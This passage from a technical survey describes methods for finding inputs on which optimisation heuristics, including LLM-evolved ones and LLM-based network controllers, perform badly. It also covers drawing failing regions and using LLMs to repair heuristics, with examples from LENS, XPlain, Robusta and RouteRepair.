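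Even on a single path, the search can stop at a local peak, an input that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. MetaEase gives no upper limit on the gap, so the tester cannot tell how much larger it could be. It also handles only numerical inputs. According to MIT EECS, the researchers want to add categorical inputs, such as job types, and to make the tool work on larger problems and more complex heuristics.

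For some programs, MetaEase does little better than random search. Arrow, the heuristic for restoring traffic after a fibre cut, has a single code path, and its gap varies little between inputs. MetaEase found the largest gaps, but random search came close because it could try many more inputs in the same time.

### LENS learns which changes make things worse

*Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues, October 2026) introduced LENS, which works without source code. It requires a description of the valid inputs, a way to run the target and a function that scores the result, usually against the optimum. LENS uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network to edit instances. The network takes the current instance as input, changes several numbers at once and receives the new gap as its reward. Unlike hill climbing, which discards failed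 attempts, the network learns from all of them which kinds of change tend to widen the gap.

Ordinary reinforcement learning usually found the rough shape of a bad instance but not the exact numbers, because an edit that improved one number often spoiled another. LENS therefore works in stages. After each stage, it freezes the numbers that matter most and continues with the rest. To measure how much number i matters, it replaces that number with M valid alternatives, one at a time:

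importance of i = current gap − average gap over the M alternatives

Suppose the search on the five-node network has reached demands of 50, 80 and 80, where the gap is 60 units. LENS might try replacing the 50 with 10, 60 and 150. The gap is zero each time, so the first demand's importance is 60. If it replaces the first 80 with 20, 75 and 150, the gaps are 30, 55 and 80. Their average is 55, which is 5 less than the original gap, so the second demand's importance is only 5. LENS would freeze the first demand at 50 and keep adjusting the other two, which can still rise to 100. Otherwise, a later edit could raise the 50 to 51 and reduce the gap to zero. With the same search budget, working in stages found gaps 50% to 1,000% larger than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

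LENS also speeds up the search by computing the gap less often. Computing it only after every second edit makes the search 1.5 times faster, but the gap it finds is 8% smaller. With every fourth edit, the search is 2.8 times faster and the gap 13% smaller. Operators can restrict the search to plausible traffic, for instance by limiting the number of large demands. LENS then replaces each edited instance with the nearest one that obeys the limits.

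Alizadeh and colleagues built LENS for systems in which an LLM or another neural network makes the decisions itself. With evolved heuristics, an LLM writes the program but takes no part in running it. LENS treats both kinds of system the same way.

| Target | What it does | Performance on test data | Largest gap found by LENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMTE | Routes traffic with an LLM | Over 99.5% accuracy | 57.5% of link capacity, or 15.4% within the limits of the training data |
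| LLMCoSolver | Chooses jobs for 200 GPUs with an LLM | Gap of at most 4 throughput units | Over 100 units on inputs close to the training data |
| Teal | Routes traffic with a smaller neural network | Over 99.5% accuracy | 64.7% of link capacity, or 9.4% with limits |

The restricted results are more worrying than the headline figure of 57.5%. For LMTE, a 15.4% gap remained when each demand and the total traffic were kept within the largest values in the training data. But these limits do not control how the traffic is spread among the demands, so the bad instances may still look unlike anything the operator has seen.

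LENS also did well on demand pinning, the one conventional heuristic in the study. On B4, it matched MetaOpt's gap without a model, although it took longer. Its gap was 7.3 times as large as that of the best simple black-box method and 3.75 times as large as MetaEase's. If LENS equalled MetaOpt, MetaEase reached only about 27% of MetaOpt's gap here, compared with 91% in its developers' slides.

The two studies used different settings. Alizadeh and colleagues allowed demands up to half the average link capacity, while the MetaEase experiments allowed up to twice that capacity. The time limits probably also differed. On demand pinning, LENS could finish in 7.5 minutes, but MetaEase took about an hour on B4 in its developers' tests. MetaEase spends part of its time on symbolic execution before it starts to climb, so a short limit puts it at a disadvantage. Such rankings are best treated as rough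 guides, and it helps to try more than one tool on the program being tested.

Evolved heuristics should be faster to test than LLMs. Most of the time spent testing LMTE was spent waiting for the language model. For demand pinning, computing the optimum took most of the time, and LENS cut the total from 23.6 minutes to 7.5 by starting each computation from the solution for a similar instance. A packing rule runs in a fraction of a second, so computing the reference solution would again take most of the time.

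### Evolving programs that write hard instances

An instance found by LENS or MetaEase is a list of numbers, and its pattern may be hard to see. *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used FunSearch to look for the pattern as well. Each candidate is a short Python program that generates an instance instead of solving one, and its score is a fixed heuristic's result on that instance divided by the optimum.

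One target was best-fit, the packing heuristic that seeded the original FunSearch experiment. Many bad inputs for such heuristics depend on the items arriving in an unlucky order, as in the four-item example, where first-fit failed in only 2 of 12 orders. Nikoleit and colleagues wanted item sizes that best-fit packs badly in almost any order, so they scored each instance by best-fit's average result over 10,000 random shuffles.

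The first program returned items of 40%, 50% and 60% of a bin. After ten runs of 2,400 LLM samples each, the best program had split two large items into small equal pieces, seven of 11.4% and five of 8%. The researchers noticed the repetition and wrote a simpler version, in which bins hold m(m + 1) units and there are m items of size m + 1 and m + 1 items of size m.

With m = 6, a bin holds 42 units, and the items are six 7s and seven 6s. The optimum puts the 7s in one bin and the 6s in another, filling both exactly. No mixture of 6s and 7s adds up to 42, so a packing with a mixed bin needs a third bin. Best-fit puts the first six arrivals into the same bin whatever their sizes. It finds the optimum only if those six are all the same size, which happens in 8 of the 1,716 distinguishable orders. Best-fit uses three bins in the other 99.5% of orders.

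As m grows, the average ratio approaches 1.5. Mathematicians had previously known only that it could reach 1.3, and they have proved that it can't exceed 1.7. Best-fit uses only one extra bin in these instances, so the new figure doesn't mean that it wastes a third of its bins on long inputs.

Nikoleit and colleagues applied the method to other problems too. The table shows how many times worse than the optimum the result can be.

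| Problem | Previous record | Local search | FunSearch alone | After human editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing with best-fit in random order | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Grouping data points into nested clusters | 1 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
| Placing fuel along a circular route | 2 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |

Local search, a method similar to hill climbing that makes small random changes to a list of numbers, came very close to FunSearch on packing. But it returned 13 unrelated sizes, from 0.3% to 54% of a bin, which nobody could have turned into a proof. It also used fewer resources, with only three minutes per attempt, so the table doesn't show how well it would do with the same resources as FunSearch.

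The final results depended heavily on human editing. The researchers removed everything that didn't affect the score, replaced constants with parameters and sometimes gave the simplified program back to FunSearch. For the fuel problem, they computed the 4.65 ratio but could not prove that it keeps rising with larger instances, although the figures suggest it does. The method also failed to reproduce known bounds for some other heuristics.

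The LLMs in these experiments were small, and a stronger one did not always help. GPT-4.1-mini wrote better programs on average than GPT-4.1-nano, but nano's best program was slightly better. Only the best program counts in this kind of search, so many attempts with a weaker model can beat fewer attempts with a stronger one. A seed program with a loop led to better instances than one with fixed numbers, because the LLM mostly replaced fixed numbers with other fixed numbers.

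### Breaking one particular program

LLMs can also read a program and look for a mistake in it. Participants in programming contests do this to each other's submissions and call it hacking. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates this with an LLM agent. A hack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, a known correct solution handles it, and the target program crashes, gives a wrong answer or exceeds its time or memory limit.

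The agent first tries to break its own testing tools. One of these, the validator, determines whether an input is permitted. The agent tries to make it accept invalid inputs and reject unusual but valid ones, and repairs it whenever either attempt succeeds. For a packing problem with items of 20 to 100 units, the agent might try items of 19 and 101 units, which the validator should reject, and items of 20 and 100 units, which it should accept. The agent tries to break the checker, which judges the target's output, in a similar way. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems.

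The agent turns to the target only after that. If it suspects that a program fails on networks with separate parts, for example, it runs the program on two unconnected nodes. Once a small probe has confirmed the weakness, the agent writes a C++ generator that can produce an input with 100,000 elements, far more than an LLM could write out directly. Two other generators work alongside it. One tries extreme sizes and structures, and the other looks for different inputs that the target gives the same hash, a short number that some programs compare instead of the full data. If there are a billion possible hashes, about 37,000 random inputs give an even chance that two of them share a hash.

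Shi and colleagues collected about 6,000 cases in which an existing test set's verdict disagreed with the program's known status. The new tests substantially increased the share of incorrect programs that the test sets reject. Experts reviewed 600 of the hacks and found them all valid. The agent targeted submissions that had passed the existing tests but failed the contest's official ones, so each was certain to contain a fault. The results therefore don't show how often the agent would find a fault in a program that has passed every test so far.

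To use the agent on heuristics, a tester would have to decide how large a gap counts as a hack. The attack on the validator can be used on heuristics as it is. It would also help the other methods here, because a search that rewards large gaps will drift towards any invalid instance that the validator accepts.

### Inputs that make a program slow

A tester can search for the slowest input by replacing the gap with running time or, better, a step count, which doesn't vary with machine load. CodeHacker's agent writes short Python scripts to calculate how many operations a program would need in the worst case, then builds a worst-case input to exceed the time limit.

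Nikoleit and colleagues used their evolved generators to settle an open question about running time. The Nemhauser–Ullmann algorithm for the knapsack problem adds items one by one and keeps a list of the best trade-offs between weight and profit. Its running time depends on the list's length at every stage. Researchers had hoped that no intermediate list would be much longer than the final one, since in every known instance it was at most about twice as long.

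FunSearch found an instance where an intermediate list was 647 times as long as the final list, while local search reached a ratio of only 1.93. In the FunSearch instance, the early items create a huge number of nearly equivalent combinations, and the last few items make almost all of them obsolete. The researchers used this pattern to prove that the running time can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the input and the final list. The final list shows no sign of this growth, so an evaluator that checked only the output would miss it.

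### Choosing a method

The time for MetaEase in the table comes from the draft and covers all its experiments.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOpt | Equations for the heuristic and the reference | Up to several days of modelling, then minutes to hours of solving | A bad instance and, if the solver finishes, proof that no instance is worse |
| Hill climbing or random search | A program to run and a reference | Almost no preparation, but many computations of the reference | A bad instance, often with a small gap |
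| MetaEase | C code and a model of the optimum | Two minutes to three days of computing | The worst instance it found on any code path |
| LENS | A program to run and a reference | Training a network for each target, which took minutes for demand pinning | A bad instance, with no explanation |
| Evolved generators | A program to run, a reference and an LLM | 5,000 to 24,000 LLM samples for packing and knapsack, plus expert time | A short program whose pattern people may be able to generalise |
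| CodeHacker | Source code, the problem statement and a correct solution | LLM calls and occasional expert help | An input that breaks one particular program |

For an evolved Python function that packs bins, LENS or an evolved generator is probably the easiest place to start, since neither requires translating the function into C. MetaEase is a better choice for a program with a few sharp thresholds, which random changes are likely to miss. Random search is worth running in any case because it is easy to set up and shows whether a more elaborate tool justifies the extra effort.

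The methods also work well together. A tester can run several and keep the largest gap, and can start one search from a bad instance found by another, much as hill climbing started from the hand-picked demands.

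## From one bad input to a failing region

The four-item example (1%, 49%, 51% and 51%), on which first-fit wastes a bin, doesn't show whether the exact sizes matter or how often such items arrive. It is also a poor test of a patch, because a program could pass by recognising these four sizes and returning the best packing, yet still waste a bin on 1%, 49%, 51% and 52%.

*Formal Methods for Network Performance Analysis* (Tahmasbi Arashloo, Beckett and Agarwal, 2023) describes the same difficulty with network traffic. Suppose a solver finds a sequence of packets that makes a scheduler unfair, and three packets enter one queue in the first time step. An engineer can't tell whether the unfairness depends on that detail. The sequence may also show only a very rare situation in which poor performance does no harm, rather than a bug.

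A tester needs a failing region, a describable part of the input space where the heuristic does badly throughout or unusually often. A region also provides a standard for judging patches. Sarker, Satter and Bultan (2026), in *Quantitative Symbolic Patch Impact Analysis*, compute the set of inputs on which a patched program behaves differently from the original. Ideally, this set matches the set of failing inputs. One Linux security patch they analysed affects 87.5% of a variable's possible values, another affects 56 values out of 2³², and a patch to the video software FFmpeg affects just one. Changing one value is enough if no other value triggers the fault, but a packing patch that changes the heuristic's behaviour on only one of thousands of failing instances is overfitted to the test.

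### How XPlain draws a region

XPlain, which Karimi and colleagues presented as a proof of concept in 2024, expands one bad input into a region in six steps.

1. MetaOpt finds an instance with a large gap.
2. XPlain draws random instances from a small box around it and computes their gaps. With four items, the box has four dimensions, one for each size.
3. It samples slices on the different sides of the box and extends the box wherever the share of bad instances is high. It stops when that share drops in every direction.
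4. The box still contains many harmless instances, so XPlain fits a regression tree to the samples. The tree asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the second item is at most 50%, and predicts a gap for each combination of answers. The answers for the original bad instance become extra conditions on the region.
5. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares gaps inside the region with gaps just outside it. XPlain keeps the region only if the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.
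6. XPlain excludes the region from MetaOpt's search and returns to step 1, until MetaOpt finds no more instances with a large gap.

Only the first and last steps need a mathematical model of the heuristic. For an evolved Python program, a tester could start from an instance found by LENS or random search and carry out the other steps by running the program. The tester would then have no proof that the search had found every region.

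### How many samples a slice needs

XPlain chooses the number of samples with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let F(g) be the share of all instances in a slice whose gap is at most g, and Fₙ(g) the same share among n independent random samples. Then

probability that Fₙ and F differ by more than ε at any g ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep this probability at or below α, it is enough that

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

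For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, both ε and α are 0.05. The formula gives 3.689/0.005 = 737.8, so 738 samples are enough. If 30% of them are bad, the true share is probably between 25% and 35%. The bound covers all values of g at once, so the tester can decide after sampling how large a gap counts as bad. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of items, but reducing the error to 0.01 takes 18,445 samples.

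The 95% confidence level applies to a single slice. A box for four items has at least eight sides, and for eight slices with 738 samples each, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than five percentage points could be as high as 40%. Reducing this to 5% takes 1,154 samples per slice. The rule is also of little help with rare failures. If 1% of a slice is bad, 738 samples contain about seven bad instances, and a margin of five percentage points can't distinguish that slice from one with no failures.

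### The region for first-fit

For first-fit, Karimi and colleagues give a box in which the first item is at most 1% and each of the others is between 49% and 51%. The tree adds two conditions, that the total is at least 150% and that the second item is at most 50%. The last column of the table follows from first-fit's rules if the sizes are drawn uniformly at random from the box.

| Part of the box | Gap predicted by the tree | Instances on which first-fit wastes a bin |
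|---|---|---|
| Total below 150% | 1% | None |
| Total at least 150%, second item at most 50% (the region) | 25% | 33% |
| Total at least 150%, second item above 50% | 3% | 7% |

The condition on the total follows from first-fit using three bins. No two of them could be merged, so each pair holds more than 100% and all three together hold more than 150%.

Two-thirds of the instances in the region are harmless. For example, it includes the instance with items of 1%, 50%, 50% and 50%, which first-fit packs into two bins. The region also misses 27% of the failures in the box, all in the bottom row. XPlain normally excludes the whole box from later searches, so it would not find them later. A user can leave the trimmed parts open to later searches, but must then limit how often XPlain revisits them, or it may never finish.

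First-fit also fails on some inputs outside the box. If the first three items are 1%, 49% and 51%, it wastes a bin for any fourth item from 51% to 99%.

### Looking for the cause in the decisions

XPlain also tries to explain the failures. The user describes the heuristic and the optimum as flow networks, in which a link from an item to a bin stands for a placement. XPlain then runs both on 3,000 instances from the region. A link scores 0 if both use it, 1 if only the optimum does and −1 if only the heuristic does. The scores show where the two tend to differ. For demand pinning on the five-node network, the heuristic and the optimum route the small demand differently, which causes the loss.

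Karimi and colleagues hypothesise that all the inputs in one connected region fail for the same reason. The map can't confirm this, because it records differences without separating causes from consequences or from harmless choices. For example, they read their map for first-fit as showing that first-fit puts a large first item into the first bin and therefore has to place the last item differently. But when the first item arrives, all the bins are empty and identical, so it can't matter which one the item goes into. The bins may just be numbered differently in the optimal solution.

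A tester can check a suspected cause by changing one decision and letting the heuristic finish. In the four-item example, two bins are enough if the 49% item goes into a new bin, while changing the last placement doesn't help. This confirms that the second placement is the mistake on this instance. The tester would need to repeat the experiment on many more instances to find out whether it is also the mistake throughout the region.

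### Code paths and readable rules

Another way to draw boundaries is to use the code paths found by symbolic execution, as in *MetaEase*, since the program's conditions separate one path from another. If demand pinning has a threshold of 50 units, the boundary is at exactly 50, whereas a sampled box might end at 49 or 51.

But a path groups inputs that the program handles in the same way, and the program may handle most of them well. In the four-item example, the first two items share a bin and the other two get a bin each. If item sizes are uniformly random between zero and a full bin, about 18% of four-item instances follow this path. In 90% of those, the best packing also needs three bins.

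Tahmasbi Arashloo and colleagues instead search for a rule that people can read and a solver can check. Their tool, FPerf, randomly adds, removes or alters conditions in a candidate rule. The solver looks for traffic that obeys the rule but causes no problem, and any such example guides the next attempt. Once all traffic that obeys the rule causes a problem, FPerf removes unnecessary conditions and tries to extend the rest to more queues.

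In one test, a scheduler had five queues and a known bug. It forgot about a queue as soon as the queue was empty, then gave priority to the next packet there as if it belonged to a new flow. FPerf found that the fifth queue gets more than its share if the other four always have packets waiting and its own traffic meets three conditions:

- at most one packet arrives in the first six time steps
- later packets arrive at least two steps apart
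- at least five packets arrive in total by the end

All traffic of this kind gets at least five packets through in 14 steps, when a fair share would be at most three. Unlike XPlain's region, the rule covers no harmless inputs.

First-fit's failures on four items also fit into readable rules, and two are enough to cover all of them.

| What happens | Example | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
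| The first two items share a bin, and the third and fourth each need a new one, although each could have shared with one of the first two | 30%, 30%, 60%, 70% | 5/6 |
| The first two items need separate bins. The third joins the first instead of the second and takes the space that the fourth needs | 50%, 60%, 30%, 50% | 1/6 |

The shares are again for uniformly random sizes, where first-fit wastes a bin on one instance in 48. The first rule covers the original example.

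As with MetaOpt's bounds, the guarantee holds only for the modelled system. FPerf's case studies used buffers with room for 10 packets, while real ones hold hundreds or thousands. *Count-Based Abstractions for Performance Verification of Contention Points* (Seyhani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the individual packets in the model with a count for each class of traffic. On a system of linked schedulers, FPerf needed over 200 seconds per check with buffers of 30 packets, while the new method took about 50 seconds with buffers of 500. Its running time depends on the number of traffic classes rather than on buffer size. With 12 classes, one check took over half an hour. Removing the classes that could never reach a given buffer cut that to 1.3 seconds.

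### Risky feature ranges in a public cloud

Large systems often describe each input by features, such as a job's size or arrival time, and a region can be a range of feature values. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (Bostandoost, Namyar and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a system that places virtual machines (VMs) on servers. One machine-learning model predicts whether a VM will use at least 65% of its processor capacity, and another predicts whether it will run for more than two hours. A variant of best-fit then uses these predictions to pack the VMs.

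The SANJESH tool first searches for prediction errors that overload the most additional servers compared with perfect predictions. It keeps error rates close to those seen in production. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time must be right on six to eight VMs out of ten. A solver then looks for VMs whose features would lead to these predictions. Because the models consist of decision trees, the predictions stay the same while each VM's features remain within certain ranges. SANJESH counts how many of these VMs share each range and reports the most common ranges. It ignores any feature whose risky values cover the feature's whole range.

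The risky range for one feature, which the researchers call only "feature A", was 0 to 0.1. They propose ignoring the processor model's prediction in that range and reserving capacity conservatively.

SANJESH's sequences carried up to four times the overload risk that replaying past workloads had revealed, and 46% of the risky feature combinations occurred in the three days of production data. Shuffling the VMs still left the risk about 3.5 times as high, so the mix of VMs matters more than their order. This weakens the proposed rule, because a range for feature A describes one VM at a time, while the overload comes from several VMs together. The rule will therefore probably catch many harmless VMs. Bostandoost and colleagues leave open whether to report the ranges that most problem VMs share or only those that all of them share.

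*EPOCH* (2026) uses individual test instances rather than regions. It records each evolved heuristic's gap on every instance and compares two heuristics by adding up the absolute differences. If one has gaps of 0%, 50% and 0% on three instances and another has 10%, 0% and 10%, they are 70 percentage points apart. The method works however many numbers an instance contains, but it can't predict how a heuristic will perform on an instance that wasn't tested.

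### Many dimensions and the choice of features

The computation needed to sample around a bad input grows quickly with problem size. With the 132 demands on B4, a box has at least 264 sides. At 738 samples per side, one round of expansion requires computing the optimum about 195,000 times. A box that is slightly too large also lies mostly outside the failing region. If the region is itself a box and the sampled one is 10% longer in all 132 dimensions, only about three samples in a million land in the region. The method of Sarker and colleagues has a similar problem, because it halves the range of every input and checks all the combinations. With 20 items, a single split produces over a million pieces.

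Better features can make a region much simpler to describe. For example, whether the third item fits into the first bin depends on the sum of the first three sizes. A tree that splits only on individual sizes has to approximate this slanted border with many small steps, but a tree that can also split on the sum needs only one split. Karimi and colleagues note that raw inputs work on small problems but would require very deep trees on large ones.

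Some useful features aren't in the instance. The distance between nodes, which Namyar and colleagues used to improve demand pinning, comes from the network map. Karimi and colleagues sketch a component that would test statements such as "the gap grows with the length of the pinned path" across many networks, but someone would still have to think of path length and add it to the vocabulary.

### Disconnected regions and coverage

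First-fit's two kinds of failure on four items lie in separate parts of the input space. Any gradual path between them passes through instances where the first two items fill a bin exactly, and first-fit is always optimal on those instances. A box that grows from the original example can therefore cover failures only up to this border. XPlain needs a new search to find the other kind, which Karimi and colleagues expect to be slow when there are many regions. Missing a region also affects later repairs, for instance in Robusta, where Karimi and colleagues use separate heuristics for separate regions.

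XPlain reports p-values of 2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ for demand pinning and 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for packing. These are strong evidence that gaps are larger inside the regions than just outside, but they don't measure what share of the failures the regions contain. More samples would lower the p-values without changing that share. With uniformly random sizes, the first-fit region above covers one in 50 million four-item instances and contains about one in three million of first-fit's failures.

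Two other numbers are more useful to an operator: the share of instances inside the region that fail, which is a third for first-fit, and the share of all failures that fall inside the region. A tester can estimate the second by running the heuristic on a sample of the real workload. If failures are too rare to appear in the sample, the tester can collect bad instances from several independent searches and count how many fall inside a region already drawn.

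## Using failures to repair the heuristic

Once a tester knows where a heuristic fails, an LLM can try to repair it by changing the program to remove that failure without creating others. An LLM can write a change in seconds, but it is harder to find the right one and make sure it causes no new failures.

Three systems use failures to repair heuristics in different ways. Karimi and colleagues built Robusta in 2025 and tested it on demand pinning. In *RouteRepair*, Ji, Huang and colleagues (2026) repaired rules for planning round trips and deliveries. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* presents a method for repairing functions that guide the search for a plan.

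| | Robusta | RouteRepair | Property-guided synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the LLM sees | Bad instances, explanations and suggestions | The program's worst and best instances, and a written diagnosis | One state in which a required property fails |
| What it may change | The whole heuristic, separately for each failing region | One scoring function inside a fixed solver | The whole function |
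| What counts as success | A smaller worst gap on a batch of instances | High recovery on the failures and little damage elsewhere | No violation found on any training task |
| Model | o4-mini | deepseek-v4-flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

### How Robusta turns failures into suggestions

Robusta uses XPlain to find regions where the original heuristic does badly. For each region, it then works as follows.

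1. One LLM call compares bad instances with normal ones from the same region and lists the patterns that go with a large gap.
2. A second call receives these patterns, the heuristic's code and an explanation of where its decisions differ from the optimum's. On the five-node network, for example, the heuristic sends traffic from node 1 to node 3 through node 2, while the optimum uses the detour. The LLM replies with ideas in plain words and writes no code.
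3. A third call receives the code, some of its worst instances and the suggestions, and writes a new heuristic. If the new code doesn't run, the LLM gets about three attempts to fix it.
4. Robusta runs the new heuristic on a batch of instances from the region. It keeps the heuristic if the worst gap shrinks, or if the gap stays the same and the code is different enough.

Karimi and colleagues tested how much each kind of feedback helps in a single step of this search. They compared a plain request for a better heuristic, the same request with bad instances, the request with bad instances and explanations, and suggestions distilled from both. For each kind, they prompted the model ten times and kept the heuristic that did best on held-out bad instances, and they found that suggestions worked best.

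They attribute this to prompt length, because long lists of traffic demands make it harder for the model to find the cause. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (2025) gives a similar example from ordinary software. Given a failing input of 3 MB, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B added only a superficial check. After a reduction program cut the input to three lines that still triggered the fault, the model wrote a correct patch.

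Variety may also explain part of the result. Robusta passes on its suggestions one at a time, so the model tries different ideas across its ten attempts, which helps when only the best attempt counts. With the other prompts, the model can try the same idea ten times.

### Robusta's results

Karimi and colleagues ran the full experiment for 50 steps on part of the Cogentco network with 20 nodes and 30 links, dividing the bad inputs into five regions. They repeated the experiment 20 times, limited every heuristic to 120 seconds and tested the results on 1,500 held-out instances.

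| | Robusta | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Worst gap, relative to demand pinning's | 0.5% | 14% |
| Average gap, relative to demand pinning's | 0.01% | 2.07% |
| Running time, relative to demand pinning's | 1.00 | 0.96 |

If demand pinning lost 1,000 units of traffic in its worst case, Robusta's heuristics would lose 5 and FunSearch's 140.

However, 0.5% isn't the repaired program's true worst case, because Karimi and colleagues tested it on the bad inputs that MetaOpt had found for demand pinning. They also approximated the explanations by running each new heuristic on these inputs. Once a heuristic did well on them, there were no failures left for Robusta to explain, so it stopped making suggestions. The result shows that the repair removed most of demand pinning's known failures, including many the LLM had never seen, but it provides little evidence about failures the repair introduced.

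One of the repaired programs, which Karimi and colleagues print in full, shows how such a failure can arise. It had no gap on the training or held-out instances for its region. It routes the demands from largest to smallest, then picks up to three links that are more than 80% full. It clears the traffic around each of these links and reroutes it with an exact solver. The prompt had included a question about whether the optimum could be computed for part of the problem, so the idea of using an exact solver didn't come from the bad instances alone.

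The printed code builds the neighbourhood of a busy link by going through the list of links and adding every node connected to one already included. Depending on the order of the list, the neighbourhood can grow to cover the whole network. On networks of 20 nodes, some of the improvement may therefore come from solving most of the problem exactly.

When the neighbourhood is smaller, the program can lose traffic, because it clears every flow that touches the neighbourhood but reroutes only the demands that start and end inside it. Suppose three links with a capacity of 100 units connect nodes 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a row, and the program lists them in that order. There are two demands, 90 units from node 1 to node 4 and 10 units from node 2 to node 3. Demand pinning carries all 100 units. The repaired program finishes with the link from 3 to 4, whose neighbourhood is nodes 2, 3 and 4. It clears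 both flows but restores only the 10 units, because the 90-unit demand starts at node 1, outside the neighbourhood.

An operator would use this program only for one region of one network, where the flaw may never matter. Still, the held-out instances for that region didn't reveal the flaw, and a new search against the repaired program might have.

Karimi and colleagues also tested a repaired heuristic, unchanged, on a network with 196 nodes, almost ten times as large as the one it was designed on. Demand pinning's worst gap there was 46%, and the repaired heuristic reduced it to 27%. The 27% figure probably also comes from inputs found for demand pinning, since the analyser would have needed a model of the new code to search again.

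That doesn't always happen. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 evolve heuristics to reduce the largest gap that MetaEase could find on small instances, then tested them on larger ones. For traffic routing, this worked about as well as scoring heuristics on a sample of the target workload. For online packing with two dimensions, the resulting heuristics did worse than first-fit on 11% of the larger instances, compared with 0.08% for heuristics scored on the sample.

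### How RouteRepair limits the damage

RouteRepair gives the LLM much less freedom. In one version, a fixed solver called guided local search looks for a short round trip through a set of cities. It makes small changes to the trip, and when these stop helping, it penalises one leg so that the search tends to avoid it. The LLM writes only the function that chooses which leg to penalise, so a bad choice can produce a long trip but not an invalid one.

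The system first measures the current program's loss (its gap as a share of the reference cost) on every instance. It then uses these losses to form three sets. The failure set F contains the instances on which the current program does worst, ranked separately for each problem size because large problems tend to have larger gaps. The strength set contains a few instances on which it does best, and the protection set A contains every instance outside F.

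An LLM acting as diagnostician receives the heuristic's code, its failures and strengths, and measurements such as the share of long legs in a trip. It writes down a likely cause, a goal for the repair and what the repair might break. RouteRepair then locks this diagnosis so that the same model, in a second role, cannot redefine the problem to suit its patch when it writes the new function.

RouteRepair tests the new program against the old one on the same instances, with the same random seeds and time. The acceptance test has two parts:

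recovery = (old average loss on F − new average loss on F) / old average loss on F

damage = average over A of max(0, new loss − old loss)

A change counts as a successful repair if recovery reaches one threshold and damage stays below another. The damage formula excludes improvements, so gains on some protected instances can't cancel losses on others.

The twelve orders of the four-item packing example show why the test needs both parts. First-fit wastes a bin in two of the orders, which form the failure set. The other ten form the protection set. Suppose an LLM proposes always opening a new bin for the second item and using first-fit for the rest.

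| Order of arrival | Bins used by first-fit | Bins used after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 49%, 51%, 51% | 3 | 2 |
| 49%, 1%, 51%, 51% | 3 | 2 |
| 1%, 51%, 49%, 51% | 2 | 3 |
| 49%, 51%, 1%, 51% | 2 | 3 |
| The other eight orders | 2 | 2 |

One wasted bin is a loss of 50%, since the optimum is two bins. Recovery is (50% − 0%)/50% = 100%. Damage is (50% + 50%)/10, or 10 percentage points. The patched heuristic wastes a bin in as many orders as before, but a tester who reran only the two known failures would think the patch had worked perfectly.

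A program that is merely different from the old one will often look better on the failure set, because that set consists of the old program's worst results. Ji and colleagues don't state the thresholds they used, and the right values depend on the application. An operator who can't tolerate any new failures would set the damage threshold to zero, which would reject many useful repairs.

A change that fails the acceptance test can stay in the evolving population if its average loss is good, so the final program isn't necessarily a verified repair. RouteRepair mainly uses the test's verdicts as a memory. It stores each diagnosis with its measured result and later shows the relevant ones to the LLM.

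### RouteRepair's results

On round trips through 20 to 200 cities, RouteRepair cut the average gap of guided local search from 1.75% to 0.76%. The table compares RouteRepair with ReEvo, an evolution loop in which the LLM writes short reflections on why some programs beat others.

| Method | LLM calls | Average gap, 20 to 200 cities | Gap, 200 cities | Gap, 500 cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard guided local search | 0 | 1.75% | 3.58% | 4.89% |
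| ReEvo | 302 | 0.69% | 1.97% | 2.34% |
| RouteRepair | 216 | 0.76% | 1.69% | 2.29% |

ReEvo did better on average, while RouteRepair used fewer calls and did better on the larger problems. When both methods wrote rules for ant colony optimisation, another kind of solver, RouteRepair had the lower average gap, but ReEvo did better with 20, 200 and 500 cities.

Repair accounts for a small part of the improvement over the standard solver. Ji and colleagues report that the final rule's gap is 16.4% smaller than that of the best rule the LLM wrote at the start. That first rule's gap was therefore about 0.91%, so all later changes contributed only 0.15 of the 0.99 percentage points gained.

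The paper's ablation, which removes one part of the system at a time, seems to point the other way.

| Version | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.76% |
| One role for diagnosis and repair | 0.93% |
| No memory of earlier repairs | 1.70% |
| No targeted repair | 1.74% |
| No failure analysis | 1.75% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that failure analysis, repair and memory provide most of the benefit. But they ran each version with only one random seed. A version that lacks only repair should still keep the best rule it starts with, so its gap of 1.74% suggests that its starting rules were probably much worse than the full system's. Running each version several times from the same starting rules would separate the effect of repair from chance differences in those rules.

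On 30 maps from the TSPLIB benchmark, the repaired rule reduced the gap from 2.05% to 1.87% but took 55% longer than standard guided local search. For deliveries by vehicles with limited capacity, RouteRepair's rule produced routes that cost 1.9% less than those of the savings heuristic, a standard method, and it beat its baseline on 253 of 256 held-out instances. These figures compare finished programs with baselines. Ji and colleagues don't report how many proposed repairs passed the acceptance test, so it is unclear how often a diagnosis led to a change that helped without doing damage.

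### Returning the first violation

Feedback can be more precise when the specification includes a property that a program can check step by step, as it does in the planning method. A planning task is to find a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, such as moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. The LLM writes a heuristic, a function h that estimates how far each state is from the goal. Hill climbing then picks actions that lead to states with lower h until it reaches the goal.

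A function is called direct if two conditions hold in every state, other than a goal, that can be reached from the start through moves that lower h:

- at least one action leads to a state with a lower h
- no action that lowers h leads to a dead end, from which the goal is out of reach

Hill climbing with a direct function always reaches the goal. Each move lowers h, so the search never revisits a state, and there are only finitely many states.

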